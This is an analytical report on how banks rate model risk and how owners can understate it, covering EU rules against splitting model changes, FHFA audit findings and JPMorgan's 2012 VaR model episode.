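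For the $12 billion mortgage model, the owner might report only the $3 billion lent this year, arguing that the model is used only for new loans. That lowers the simplified score from 60 to 40 and moves the model to tier 3. The argument has some merit, since this year's pricing errors affect only this year's loans. But the model also priced the older loans still on the books, so the bank remains exposed to any errors in those prices.

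People can disagree in good faith about which measure is right, so an unusually low figure doesn't show that the owner meant to understate the risk. It is more suspicious if the owner switched measures just as the model approached a cut-off, or used a different measure from the owners of similar models. A bank can prevent much of this by setting the measure for each type of model in advance.

The number of users can be disputed in a similar way. Two analysts may run the mortgage model while 200 loan officers see its results on their screens. The analysts' manager might report two users, but the Prudential Regulation Authority defines a user as someone who relies on a model's output for business decisions, which would include the loan officers. Under the PRA's principles, the owner is accountable for the model being in the correct tier and its inventory entry being accurate, so a UK owner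 can't leave the accuracy of these figures to the second line.

### Leaving out downstream uses

The purpose of a model can matter as much as its size. According to Kiritz and colleagues, most firms see the least potential impact in general business uses such as direct mail, budgeting and staff pay. Many see the highest risk in financial accounting and regulatory reporting, which include loss allowances and regulatory capital. Some firms rank pricing and risk management level with these uses, and others rank them lower. Describing a pricing model as a planning aid may therefore lower its tier more at one bank than at another.

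Indirect uses are easier to omit than direct ones. Suppose the mortgage model sends its default probabilities to a second model, which calculates the bank's loss allowance. The owner accurately describes the mortgage model as a pricing tool but doesn't mention the second model. The mortgage model's score drops from 80 to 60 because it loses the 20 points for regulatory use. On the published scorecard, the omission could also reduce the complexity score, because feeding other models counts towards it.

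No owner can trace every consequence of a model's output, so some limit on the search is reasonable. When Canadian institutions asked how far downstream they had to look, OSFI removed the explicit reference to downstream risks from its guideline and told them to decide what was reasonable based on the model's risk rating. This is circular, because the rating depends partly on the model's downstream effects. A low initial rating justifies a short search, which finds few uses and so appears to confirm the rating. A bank could avoid this by tracing every model's output one or two steps before rating it.

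A model can also gain new uses after its first rating. The Federal Reserve describes extra analysis as sound practice when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. MathWorks' commentary *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026) describes repurposing models across products and markets as routine on trading desks, and argues that every new use should trigger a formal reassessment. MathWorks sells modelling software, so it has a commercial interest in how banks manage models, and it offers no figures. The recommendation still makes sense, because the team that starts a new use may not be the team that certifies the model, and an owner can omit a use they don't know about.

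Regulators differ in how much they expect banks to record about their models. UK banks' inventories should compare each model's intended use with its actual use. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and calls for a list of dependencies and approved uses for every model with more than negligible risk. The US Federal Reserve says only that an effective inventory has enough information to understand the models' risks. If a bank never required a list of uses, it is harder to call a missing use a false record.

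### Calling a model something else

If the owner can persuade the bank that a tool isn't a model, the tool needs no score. This has been easier in the US since April 2026, because the definition of a model there excludes simple arithmetic and many rule-based processes.

A model's owner can try to avoid validation by calling the model a calculator. For example, an analyst might fit a regression to past mortgage defaults and put the resulting default rates in a table, arranged by credit score and loan size. The lending system looks up each applicant's rate and multiplies it by the loan amount. The Federal Reserve excludes rule-based processes from its definition of a model only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. The table is based on a regression, so it should count as a model if the method is "complex", a term US regulators don't define. The owner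 can argue that a lookup table isn't complex, and a reviewer who sees only the table may never learn about the regression.

Suppose instead that a committee of experienced lenders chooses the default rates. In the US, the owner then has a stronger argument that the table isn't a model, since the lenders may not have used any formal theory. That argument is weaker in the UK, where the definition explicitly covers inputs based on expert judgement. It is weaker still in Canada, where OSFI includes methods that apply "judgmental assumptions" to data. When institutions complained that this definition was too broad, OSFI replied that it had kept it broad on purpose.

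The Prudential Regulation Authority had a similar dispute over its definition of a model, which several respondents said was wider than the American one of 2011 because it included qualitative outputs. The regulator answered that it wanted to cover systems such as machine-learning tools that recommend products to customers. Respondents also worried about its approach to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. The regulator gave electronic trading and anti-money-laundering systems as examples, and said banks should consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to such methods even if they don't classify them as models. Calling a system "rule-based" therefore doesn't exempt a UK bank from considering these controls, although the bank still decides what to apply. These details come from the 2023 text. The regulator had updated *SS1/23*, which sets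 out the principles, by August 2026, according to its online rulebook.

A tool outside the definition of a model may still need some checks. UK banks should test whether calculators and spreadsheets that support business decisions are implemented and used correctly. In Canada, a bank may exempt models with negligible risk from most requirements, but it needs a robust process to approve and track the exemptions. US regulators leave the controls on excluded tools to each bank, but they can still take action if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

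Many tools really are calculators. One that works out a monthly payment from the balance, interest rate and term gives the right answer if its arithmetic is right. An estimated default rate can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, and validation exists to find that kind of error. MathWorks advises US banks to review their inventories and remove tools that no longer meet the definition. The new guidance permits this, but it also gives owners who want to avoid validation a good opportunity to propose removing their tools.

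### Pilots that never end

A bank may want to try a new default-prediction model on a few hundred loans before paying for a full validation. The exposure is small, the trial produces data that validators can use, and the bank can stop it if the results are poor. The low exposure score is correct at that point, but not if the owner keeps renewing and expanding the pilot while the tier stays the same.

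A low temporary rating can also delay the review that would correct it. OSFI allows a bank to give a model a temporary rating and confirm it when the model goes through review or approval. If the bank reviews its highest-rated models first, models with low temporary ratings wait the longest. Banks could avoid this by placing every unreviewed model in tier 1. Owners would then want a prompt review, but validators would have more urgent work.

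US banks can also use a model before validation if the business need is urgent. MathWorks warns that this exception could become the easiest option for any model a trading desk wants to use quickly. The company recommends a written assessment of the model's limitations, named controls and a firm deadline for validation. Its warning is a prediction about how banks might behave, as the guidance had been out for less than four months at the time.

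A genuine pilot should have a maximum volume and an end date. Without these limits, the label "pilot" describes only what the owner originally intended. The label might even justify a higher tier. OSFI tells institutions to pay special attention to models that run outside the production environment (the controlled systems a bank uses for daily business), because the usual safeguards may be missing and the risk may be higher than expected.

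A bank can also list a model as "retired" while staff keep using it. OSFI expects banks to keep decommissioned models for a time as benchmarks or fallbacks, so staff could still use one for ordinary decisions. The UK inventory covers decommissioned models and those still in development, so neither status should hide a model.

### Taking credit for controls

Suppose the mortgage model has 80 points and its owner argues that underwriters check every decision, which halves the risk. If the bank accepts this and halves the score, the model drops from tier 1 to tier 3, and its score measures residual risk instead of inherent risk. The underwriters' checks may be excellent, but validators would then do far less to find out whether the model needs them.

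UK and Canadian regulators want ratings to reflect inherent risk. OSFI, the Canadian regulator, says residual risk shouldn't drive the main oversight of a model, though it considers both inherent and residual risk useful in reports to senior managers. The two kinds of risk are hard to separate in practice. On the scorecard from Kiritz and colleagues, moving a model from a spreadsheet to a system run by the IT department lowers its score by 5 points, enough to move an 80-point model down to tier 2. They accept controls as a scoring factor only if the model's tier is unlikely to affect those controls.

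Some proposals deliberately include controls in a model's risk score. Kiritz and colleagues describe one by Keenan (2015) that uses a "risk mitigation index" to rate the quality of each model's controls. They also mention a few firms whose scorecards have a factor for missing or outdated validations and unresolved problems. If such a factor can only raise the risk score, the model's owner has a reason to fix problems but gets no reduction for promising controls.

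Limits on use are harder to classify. If the lending software blocks use of the model for loans above $50,000, the bank's exposure is smaller and a lower score is accurate. If the limit is only a rule in the staff manual, it depends on people following it and is better treated as a control. Human review is similarly hard to classify, because an underwriter who makes the real decision changes what the model is used for.

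### Not reporting growth

An owner can keep a model in too low a tier by doing nothing while the business grows. Growth can increase exposure and the number of users, and may bring new uses. Some delay in re-rating is normal, since no bank re-rates every model each time it makes a loan. But the delay may be longest for models in the lowest tier, because under OSFI's guideline a model's current rating helps determine how soon the bank reassesses the model.

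For example, a bank might have a model that covers $0.9 billion of loans, a total growing by 60% a year. The model has no regulatory use and scores 15 points for complexity and 5 for operations. The bank reassesses tier 3 models every three years.

| Year | Exposure | True score | True tier | Recorded tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.9 billion | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | $3.7 billion | 40 | 3 | 3 |
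| 4 | $5.9 billion | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | $9.4 billion | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | $15.1 billion | 60 | 2 | 2 |

The bank notices in year 6 that the portfolio is three times the size that should have moved the model to tier 2. The owner may have answered every question truthfully at each reassessment. If the bank's policy also required owners to report growth between reassessments, the owner would have breached it by not reporting the growth in years 4 and 5.

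OSFI partly addresses this by letting a rating reflect a portfolio's growth as well as its size. A model for a fast-growing portfolio could then start in a higher tier while the portfolio is still small. The monitoring that the Federal Reserve suggests for immaterial models works best if the exposure figure comes directly from the bank's ledgers rather than from the model's owner.

### One tier per model or one per use

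Most banks give each model a single tier that takes all its uses into account. Others rate each combination of a model and a use as if it were a separate model, according to Kiritz and colleagues. They think a bank should rate uses separately if it validates them separately, and give the model a single rating if one validation covers all its uses.

Rating each use of a model separately can lower its tier just as splitting the model does, even when no one is trying to mislead the bank. Suppose the default model prices $4 billion of new mortgages, sets limits on $4 billion of home-equity credit, and helps choose which borrowers with another $4 billion of loans should get a refinancing offer. The model as a whole would have 60 points and be in tier 2, but each use would have only 40 points and be in tier 3. Firms that rate by use often apply the highest of the resulting tiers to the whole model.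 That rule helps when one use is much riskier than the others, but here the risk is spread evenly, so the model is still in tier 3.

A single tier per model avoids this problem but gives owners more reason to hide uses, because each use they declare can raise the tier for everything the model does. If the same default model also fed the loss allowance for the new mortgages, it would have 80 points and all its uses would be treated as tier 1. The owner could avoid this by omitting the allowance, or by recording a copy of the model for the allowance alone. With a tier per use, the allowance would have 60 points and be in tier 2, and the other uses could stay in tier 3. The owner would then have less to gain from hiding the allowance, unless the bank applied the highest tier to every use.

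| Route | One tier per model | One tier per model and use |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading exposure over several uses | Closed if the bank adds up all uses | Open |
| Leaving out a use | Open, and can lower the tier for every use | Open, but the missing use has no rating of its own |
| Making a copy for the riskiest use | Open | Little to gain, unless the highest tier applies to all uses |
| Splitting one use by region or product | Open | Open |

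Whether a bank rates each use or the model as a whole, an owner can still call a model a calculator, extend a pilot or claim credit for controls. A bank can close the gap in the three-use example by doing both and applying the highest tier. This adds little work for a model with three uses, but for one with 40, someone has to keep 41 ratings up to date, and the owner will probably supply most of the facts for them.

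## European rules against splitting model changes

Banks also rate the changes they make to their models. When an EU bank revises a model that it uses to calculate its capital, it has to decide whether the change is important enough to need a supervisor's permission. For lesser changes, the bank only has to notify the supervisor. Rating a change as lesser saves work and delay, much as a low tier does, but it benefits the whole bank and not just the model's owner. A bank can get the lower rating by splitting a large change into small ones. The EU banned this in 2014, and its banking agency proposed more detailed rules in 2026.

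### Three classes of change

EU banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted exposure, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Many banks use weights that regulators set. With permission, a bank can instead use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would then lose, which is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Supervisors approve each rating system, meaning the models for a type of loan together with their data, controls and IT.

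Suppose a bank revises its mortgage default model and the new version predicts fewer defaults. The bank's risk-weighted exposure falls, so it needs less capital. The new version may well be more accurate, but the bank benefits from the lower prediction even if that prediction is wrong.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), such changes fall into three classes:

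| Class | What the bank must do | Reduction in risk-weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Get permission first | 1.5% of the group's total, or 15% of the rating system's own figure |
| Notified in advance | Notify the supervisor at least two months before | 5% of the rating system's own figure |
| Notified afterwards | Notify the supervisor at least once a year | Anything smaller |

A change can also fall into either of the upper classes because of its type, regardless of its effect on capital. Only reductions in the capital requirement count towards the size thresholds, so a change that raises the requirement needs permission only if its type makes it material.

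Article 3 prohibits a bank from splitting one material change into several changes of lower materiality. It also requires a bank that is in doubt to choose the class with the highest potential materiality. This second rule depends on the bank admitting to doubt, so a bank that is confident in a low classification, or claims to be, can keep it until a supervisor objects.

The 2014 ban shows that rule-makers foresaw splitting, but not that banks were doing it, since legislators often close a loophole before anyone uses it. The text also gives no test for when two modifications count as one change, which can affect how they are classified.

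### A change in three parts

The two thresholds for a material change use different denominators. For the 1.5% test, the bank divides the reduction by the whole group's risk-weighted exposure for credit and dilution risk, or by its own total if it belongs to no group. (Dilution risk is the risk that an amount owed to the bank shrinks, for example because a buyer returns goods.) For the 15% test, the bank divides the reduction by the rating system's own risk-weighted exposure. Both denominators are the figures before the change, and the bank assumes that its loans stay the same.

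Suppose a standalone bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, including €20 billion under its mortgage rating system. A change to the default model cuts the mortgage figure by 12%, or €2.4 billion. If the bank has to hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted exposure, the change frees €240 million.

| Recorded as | Reduction in each part | Share of the rating system | Share of the bank's total | Class by size |
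|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | €2.4 billion | 12% | 2.4% | Material |
| Two equal parts | €1.2 billion | About 6% | 1.2% | Notified in advance |
| Three equal parts | €0.8 billion | About 4% | 0.8% | Notified afterwards |

Made as a single change, the revision stays below 15% of the rating system but exceeds 1.5% of the total, so the bank needs permission. If the bank splits the revision into two parts, neither needs permission. With three parts, each also falls below the 5% threshold for advance notice. The base shrinks a little after each part, but even the third part is only 4.3% of what is left in the rating system.

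The result also depends on who owns the bank. If the same bank were a subsidiary of an EU group with a total of €300 billion, the undivided change would be 0.8% of the group's total. The change would need advance notice but not permission, so the bank would have much less reason to split it.

Splitting a change helps a bank only when the change is judged material by its size. If a change is material because of its type, each part will usually be material too. A bank can easily spread a recalibration over three steps, but it can hardly switch from a simple regression to a neural network in stages.

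### Fewer material changes

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, wants size to matter more. It published its final draft of amendments to the 2014 regulation, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), on 30 March 2026. The Commission received the draft the same day, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no clear sign that the Commission had adopted it, so the 2014 rules apparently still applied.

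The EBA's main reason for the reform is that supervisors are overloaded. Banks' requests to change their models had been determining what supervisors worked on, which left less capacity to investigate weaknesses that supervisors had found themselves. The queue of requests also delayed banks that wanted to fix faulty models. Respondents to the EBA's consultation complained that approval had sometimes taken several years for banks supervised by the European Central Bank. The EBA (2026) announced the draft alongside the central bank's own work to simplify approvals.

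Under the draft, only fundamental changes remain material regardless of size. These include switching between simple and complex types of model, switching between internal and external data on defaults, and some changes to the definition of default. Many other changes, such as adding a new risk driver (a variable the model uses to predict default) or recalibrating after data quality improves, would move down to advance notice unless they crossed a size threshold.

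The EBA considered relying on size alone, but estimated that this would have reduced the number of material changes over the previous three years by about 70%, which it thought was too large a cut. If that estimate is right, about 70% of material changes had qualified only because of their kind. Splitting those changes to get below a size threshold would have been pointless under the 2014 rules. The draft saves supervisors time, but it could make splitting work for changes that are no longer material by kind.

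The EBA also considered lowering the size thresholds to catch more of these changes, but decided against it because lower thresholds would mostly have caught changes that didn't need supervisors' attention. It kept some qualitative criteria, partly because a change in how a model ranks borrowers may have little effect on capital today but a large one at another stage of the business cycle.

For some fundamental changes, the bank would set its own cut-off. When a bank revises its definition of default, for example, it would count the loans or borrowers that move into or out of default and divide by the number of defaults before the change. If there were 2,000 defaults and the new definition reclassified 150 cases, the ratio would be 7.5%. The change would be material at a bank with a 5% cut-off but not at one with a 10% cut-off, so the second bank would have no need to split it. Some respondents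 asked for a common figure, but the EBA replied that banks' models and portfolios vary too much.

Banks would have to tell supervisors which cut-off they had chosen. But they would no longer have to give advance notice of changes to their policy for classifying model changes, only notice afterwards, so a supervisor might learn of a looser policy only once the bank had begun to use it.

### Grouping and the phasing exception

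The draft keeps both safeguards in Article 3 and explains what counts as one change. A bank would have to assess modifications to the same rating system together if they are of the same nature or if it makes them at the same time. The EBA's example is a new method for estimating what a bank recovers from collateral, which counts as one change even if the bank applies it to some types of collateral first and to others later.

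In the mortgage example, the three steps are of the same nature because they belong to one recalibration, so the bank would have to add them up. The combined effect is again 12% and 2.4%, which makes the change material. The case is less clear if the bank revises the calibration in January, the treatment of collateral in May and a safety margin in September. These modifications aren't simultaneous, and the bank could argue that they differ in nature. The general ban on splitting would still apply, but a supervisor would have to show that the three were one change.

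The draft lets a bank split modifications of the same nature that it introduces over more than a year, if this makes implementation more effective and efficient. The bank must notify the supervisor of a phased plan, and can then test each part separately against the size thresholds. If the mortgage bank spread its three steps over 14 months, each would again be 0.8% of the total, so none would need permission on the basis of size.

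There are good reasons for an exception. Respondents pointed out that if a bank had to have every part of a change ready before applying, it couldn't phase anything in, and finished improvements would have to wait. The EBA accepted these practical concerns and amended its proposal. But the exception gives a bank that could finish a change in 11 months a reason to take 13.

Phasing could bring capital relief sooner than asking for permission. Suppose approval takes two years, and the bank could instead introduce a third of the change now, a third after seven months and the rest after 14. Ignoring notice periods, it would get about 71% of the full relief over those two years, while a bank that waited for approval would get none.

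The plan lets the supervisor see the whole change, which secret splitting would not. Supervisors could also still act against a change after the bank notified them of it. For changes notified in advance, they have two months to reclassify the change as material, which would stop the bank from going ahead. However, the draft doesn't require supervisors to approve the plan and sets no deadline for sending it. How much the exception weakens the ban will depend on how carefully supervisors read these plans and whether they question the claim that phasing is more efficient.

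### Several rating systems, and changes that cancel out

The draft also counts a change affecting several rating systems as a separate change to each. Suppose the bank with a €100 billion total applies a new collateral method to three rating systems of €10 billion each, and each figure falls by €1 billion. Each reduction is 10% of its rating system and 1% of the total, so none is material by size, although together they make up 3% of the total. The EBA considered adding such effects together but chose separate tests, mainly because these could be simpler and less burdensome for banks.

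This rule favours a bank with many small rating systems, much as splitting a whole model can lower its tier. But a bank can't easily create more rating systems to benefit from it, because each new one needs its own permission.

Grouping can lower a change's class. Under the draft's wording, a bank must assess modifications together if it makes them simultaneously, and their effects on capital can then offset each other. Suppose one change cuts the mortgage rating system's figure by €1.8 billion, which is 1.8% of the bank's total and therefore material. If the bank corrects a data error on the same day and this adds €0.5 billion, the combined reduction is 1.3% and no longer material by size. The bank would have to report the effect of each modification, so the supervisor could see what had happened, but the bank would only have to notify the supervisor instead of applying for approval.

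The EBA was aware of this problem in a related case. Respondents wanted to offset the effect of applying one rating system to more loans against the effect of applying another to fewer. The EBA refused because supervisors wouldn't want the two effects to cancel out.

If a bank makes more loans of a type that a rating system already covers, it isn't extending the system, so the regulation doesn't require it to notify anyone. The loans covered by a rating system could therefore grow from €5 billion to €20 billion without any change that the bank has to classify.

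### A check by the bank's validators

Under the 2014 rules, a bank must send its supervisor an independent review or validation report when it applies for permission to change a model, but not when it only notifies the supervisor of a change. A bank that has put a change in too low a class therefore doesn't have to send the document most likely to reveal the mistake.

The draft partly corrects this. The bank would have to explain its choice of class for every change it notifies, and its validators or another independent reviewer would have to assess that explanation first. Banks objected that reviewing minor extensions would overburden their validators. The final draft doesn't require banks to send a full validation report with a notification.

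A reviewer who looks at all the recent changes to a rating system could recognise three recalibrations as a single change. But although validators are independent of the model's owner, they are still part of the bank. If the bank has been waiting two years to use a better model, its validators may want to avoid another application as much as their colleagues do.

The EBA published no figures on how often banks split changes. It reviewed a sample of supervisors' model investigations from 2022 to 2024, but only to estimate how many changes would be material under new criteria, and it warned that the sample might not represent future changes. The longer rule on grouping could be a response to actual splitting, or to banks' questions about what "changes of the same nature" meant. The EBA also thought the wording of the 2014 lists had probably led banks to over-classify some changes to the years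 of data behind their estimates as material.

### The 2025 rules for market risk

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2025) sets a different safeguard for models of market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets when prices move. Supervisors must treat modifications that a bank submits separately as one change if they are similar in nature or related in scope. They must also separate unrelated modifications that a bank submits together, which would prevent the kind of offsetting that the EBA's draft seems to allow for credit risk.

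A bank needs permission for a change that reduces its combined market-risk figure by 10% or more. It must notify the supervisor of smaller changes four weeks in advance, with additional information if the reduction is between 5% and 10%. Further thresholds apply to increases and to the separate components of the figure. Three related changes that each reduce the combined figure and every component by 4% would each need only a basic notification. But if the supervisor treats them as one change, the reduction is about 12% and the bank needs permission.

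Banks must notify their supervisor of even minor changes before making them, so the supervisor has a chance to spot the pattern in time. To do so, it has to connect each notice to the earlier ones, which may be hard if they arrive months apart. Validators must verify the bank's assessment of materiality in their report, but the bank doesn't have to include that report with a basic notification. In the example, the supervisor would receive all three notifications without the report.

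A bank that is in doubt about the class must send the supervisor a note that justifies its choice and presents the alternatives, and the supervisor may then change the class. This is less strict than the rule for credit risk, which requires a bank in doubt to choose the highest class.

Banks also have some discretion over the measurements. They test a change over 15 consecutive business days, which they choose from the nine months before the submission. The days must represent normal trading, and the bank has to justify its choice. A bank could still look for a period when the change happened to make little difference.

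These rules have had little use in practice, so they are hard to judge. The regulation took effect on 3 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025). But the Commission had postponed the EU's new market-risk capital rules by two years and planned temporary adjustments to them from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*.

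## What investigations, audits and surveys of banks report

Government audits, a Senate subcommittee investigation and several industry surveys have covered how banks and mortgage companies manage their models. None proves that a business line deliberately lowered a model's tier, but supervisors keep many of their findings confidential, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The closest cases are a regulator that didn't rate its own models and a JPMorgan trading unit that badly wanted its measured risk to fall.

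### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or package them into securities. Both companies rate their own models. The FHFA Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency's work, counted the ratings as of early 2019 in *Despite FHFA's Recognition of Significant Risks* (2020).

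| Company | Models | Rated high-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | 291 | 97 | 33% |
| Freddie Mac | 129 | 23 | 18% |

The two companies do much the same business, so the gap could mean that Freddie Mac was rating its models too low. It could also have innocent causes, since each company ranks its models against its own inventory and the two may divide similar work between different numbers of models. The count is also open to dispute, because FHFA's examiners said that only 76 of Fannie Mae's high-risk models were active and the other 21 were still in development. The inspector general was evaluating how closely FHFA examined high-risk models, not whether the companies had rated them correctly.

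From 2014 to 2019, examiners completed 21 targeted examinations, the agency's term for its deepest reviews. These covered 24 of the 120 high-risk models, or four a year. At that pace, examining every model once would take 30 years. Examiners finished fewer than half of the examinations in the year they had planned, and the agency had no internal rule on how often to examine a high-risk model.

These figures exclude the other 300 models. If Fannie Mae had rated a mortgage model too low, the model would have been missing from the list the inspector general used to measure coverage. Auditors who start from a company's own high-risk list can find models on it that examiners neglected, but they can't find models that were wrongly left off.

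The examiners in charge blamed limited resources. They said they had been reassured by examining each company's overall framework for managing model risk, which meant relying on the second line. But they had examined each framework only once in the six years, and they ordered both companies to correct deficiencies. One of the two companies still had open orders when the inspector general reported.

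FHFA objected that the evaluation ignored its ongoing monitoring, which runs alongside targeted examinations. The inspector general replied that monitoring doesn't provide the same depth as those examinations. FHFA had a point if the question was how much total attention the models got. But depth probably matters more for finding a wrong rating, since an examiner would have to trace where a model's output goes and compare that with what its owner declared.

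Three years later, the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Completed Examination Work* (2023) was more favourable. It found that examiners had done enough work on seven credit default models to judge whether they met the agency's expectations. This isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the later evaluation counted monitoring and follow-up work as well as targeted examinations. The inspector general also didn't assess the quality of the examinations. Examiners had criticised some of the companies' practices but considered none of them unsafe or unsound, and they didn't tell either company to stop using a model. The criticisms are redacted in the published version, so the public can't tell whether any of them concerned a rating.

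The same evaluation also describes an older failure. In 2008 FHFA found that the models behind Fannie Mae's credit decisions did not fully account for Alt-A loans, a class of mortgage that often required less proof of income, or for other new kinds of loan. The agency later reported that the two companies improved their credit models only after buying or guaranteeing hundreds of billions of dollars in risky loans. Almost any tiering tool would put a model that guides Fannie Mae's mortgage purchases in the top tier. A correct tier wouldn't have been enough here, because the business changed faster than anyone revised the models.

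### A regulator with unrated models

FHFA also supervises the 11 Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other financial institutions. It expects them to list all their models, rank each by inherent risk and update the list at least quarterly. One of the agency's offices also runs models to check these banks' estimates of market risk. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *The Division of Federal Home Loan Bank Regulation Needs to Improve Controls* (2025), an audit covering 2024, found that the office had not updated its own model inventory since 2018 and that the inventory contained no risk ratings or validation schedule.

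The office had last obtained an independent validation of its main model in 2022, and three low-priority recommendations from that validation were still open. In 2021, it had also suspended work on comparing one type of model's predictions with actual results. Staff said the office had let these controls lapse mainly because it was short of resources and market disruptions had made the historical data less useful. An official agreed that the office needed periodic validation but didn't think the gap was excessive given the relative risk of its models.

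A model owner seeking a low tier would make the same argument. Here the office that ran the models made it, and there was no recorded rating to test it against. The official may have been right, since the office uses its models to compare results and decide what to ask the banks about, so a mistake would misdirect supervisors rather than cause a trading loss. But a rating is recorded in advance so that nobody has to take the owner's word about a model's risk once its validation is late.

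The auditors did not accuse anyone of hiding risk, and they found that the office had kept up some other controls. All seven model changes they sampled had gone through the required procedure. A public agency earns no trading profit from a model and has no sales targets. Workload alone seems to have been enough for its staff to neglect validation and to justify this by citing the models' modest risk. This fits the theory that reviewers as well as owners can prefer a low rating, although the evidence comes from only one office.

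### Models left out of the inventory

The overwhelmed validation unit that Kiritz and colleagues describe tried to reduce its workload by dropping all non-statistical models from its framework, which goes further than giving them a low rating. These included the stress-testing and anti-money-laundering models that led to the unit's trouble with supervisors. A tiering tool would probably have ranked some of them at or near the top.

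This is the closest that Kiritz and colleagues come to a case of models escaping validation for convenience, although the pressure came from the second line, which is not where it is usually suspected. They don't name the institution or give its size or the date of the case, so nobody can verify the account or tell how much of the exclusion reflected a sincere view about what counts as a model. That explanation is harder to defend if the case dates from after 2011, because the US guidance issued that year covered methods based partly or wholly on judgement.

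One of the three consultants had dealt with a similar workload at Fannie Mae, where he built a tiering scorecard to organise the huge validation effort for its 2005–06 restatement of accounts. This kind of tiering is safer than excluding a whole category.

Banks can also leave models out of their inventories openly. In 2024 the Risk Management Association (RMA) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Of those whose banks had AI or machine-learning tools, 66% included the tools in their model inventory, down from 90% in 2022. RMA attributes the drop partly to banks trying to work out how generative AI differs from older models. That is plausible, since many tools that summarise documents don't produce estimates. But 61% of respondents said AI tools are no different from a classic model when it comes to validation, and only 44% said they always validated them. At least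 some banks therefore seem to be leaving out tools that their own risk leaders think should get the usual checks.

The drop shows how quickly the contents of an inventory can change when a new type of tool arrives and the definition is unsettled. It isn't evidence of concealment, because the respondents volunteered these answers. The drop also came well before US regulators excluded generative AI from their guidance in April 2026.

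PwC asked 65 institutions in late 2024 what criteria they used to decide whether something was a model. Most named the processing method, 37% named how often staff use it, and 20% named the environment in which it runs. None named its use in business decisions. Frequency is a risky criterion because a bank may run its stress-testing model only once or twice a year, while a marketing team may run a model for choosing mail recipients every morning. The question was open-ended, so some institutions may have considered business use without mentioning it.

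### JPMorgan's credit-derivatives loss

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss, summarised its findings in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). The letter is partly advocacy, because Levin was arguing that banks should have less discretion over their models, but it draws heavily on the bank's emails and testimony from its staff.

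In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would lower the bank's capital requirement. The simplest way was to sell positions, which traders estimated would cost between $400 million and $516 million. The bank's later review estimated that selling 35% of the portfolio would reduce risk-weighted assets by $10 billion. With a capital requirement of 10%, for example, that would have freed $1 billion of capital. The head of the office, Ina Drew, asked whether there was a way to avoid a "fire sale". The traders then bought large positions that they expected to offset the risk of the existing ones. Between January and March 2012 the portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to about $157 billion in face value, and it became clear that the trades were adding risk.

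#### A high figure and a low one

Two models produced very different results for the office's risk. The first calculated the comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at 99% confidence. At the end of February this estimate rose to $6.3 billion, more than four times what it had been less than seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". The bank's head of quantitative research defended the result and pointed out that the office had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in the meantime.

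The eventual loss was very close to $6.3 billion partly by luck, so Levin gives the model too much credit in counting this as an accurate prediction. The model was meant to describe a very bad year, but the losses came in what Levin calls a relatively benign credit environment, and the traders made some of their largest purchases after the warning. Still, the jump was a correct sign that the portfolio had become far more dangerous, and the bank could have acted on it before the worst trades.

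The second model calculated value at risk (VaR), the amount that a portfolio might lose in one day in ordinary markets, again at a chosen level of confidence. In January the office exceeded its VaR limit. At the end of that month it switched to a new VaR model, developed by its own staff, and its reported VaR fell by about half, which put the office back within its limit even though it hadn't sold anything. The bank returned to the older model in May, after the losses became public.

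JPMorgan's task force report of January 2013 describes how the new model was approved. Staff in the office pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead.

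If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the average is 1.1%, so the change is about 18% of the average. The faulty formula divides by the sum, 2.2%, and gives about 9%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every measured change. Lower measured volatility produces a lower VaR.

#### Error or manipulation

According to Levin, one of the subcommittee's key findings was that some risk and capital models "have been manipulated to understate bank risk and capital requirements". Risk.net, a trade publication, also used "manipulated" in its headline on the Senate report, *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*. JPMorgan Chase's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) used milder language, calling the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems in early 2012 poor. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan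 as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), a hostile blog post, assumed that the bank had known the new VaR model would allow much larger risks.

The error in the formula doesn't prove intent, because dividing by a sum instead of an average is an easy mistake, and someone who wanted to falsify VaR could have chosen a method that was harder to detect. The pressure on the reviewers is better evidence, because it shows that the office wanted the new model in use as soon as possible and had an obvious reason to.

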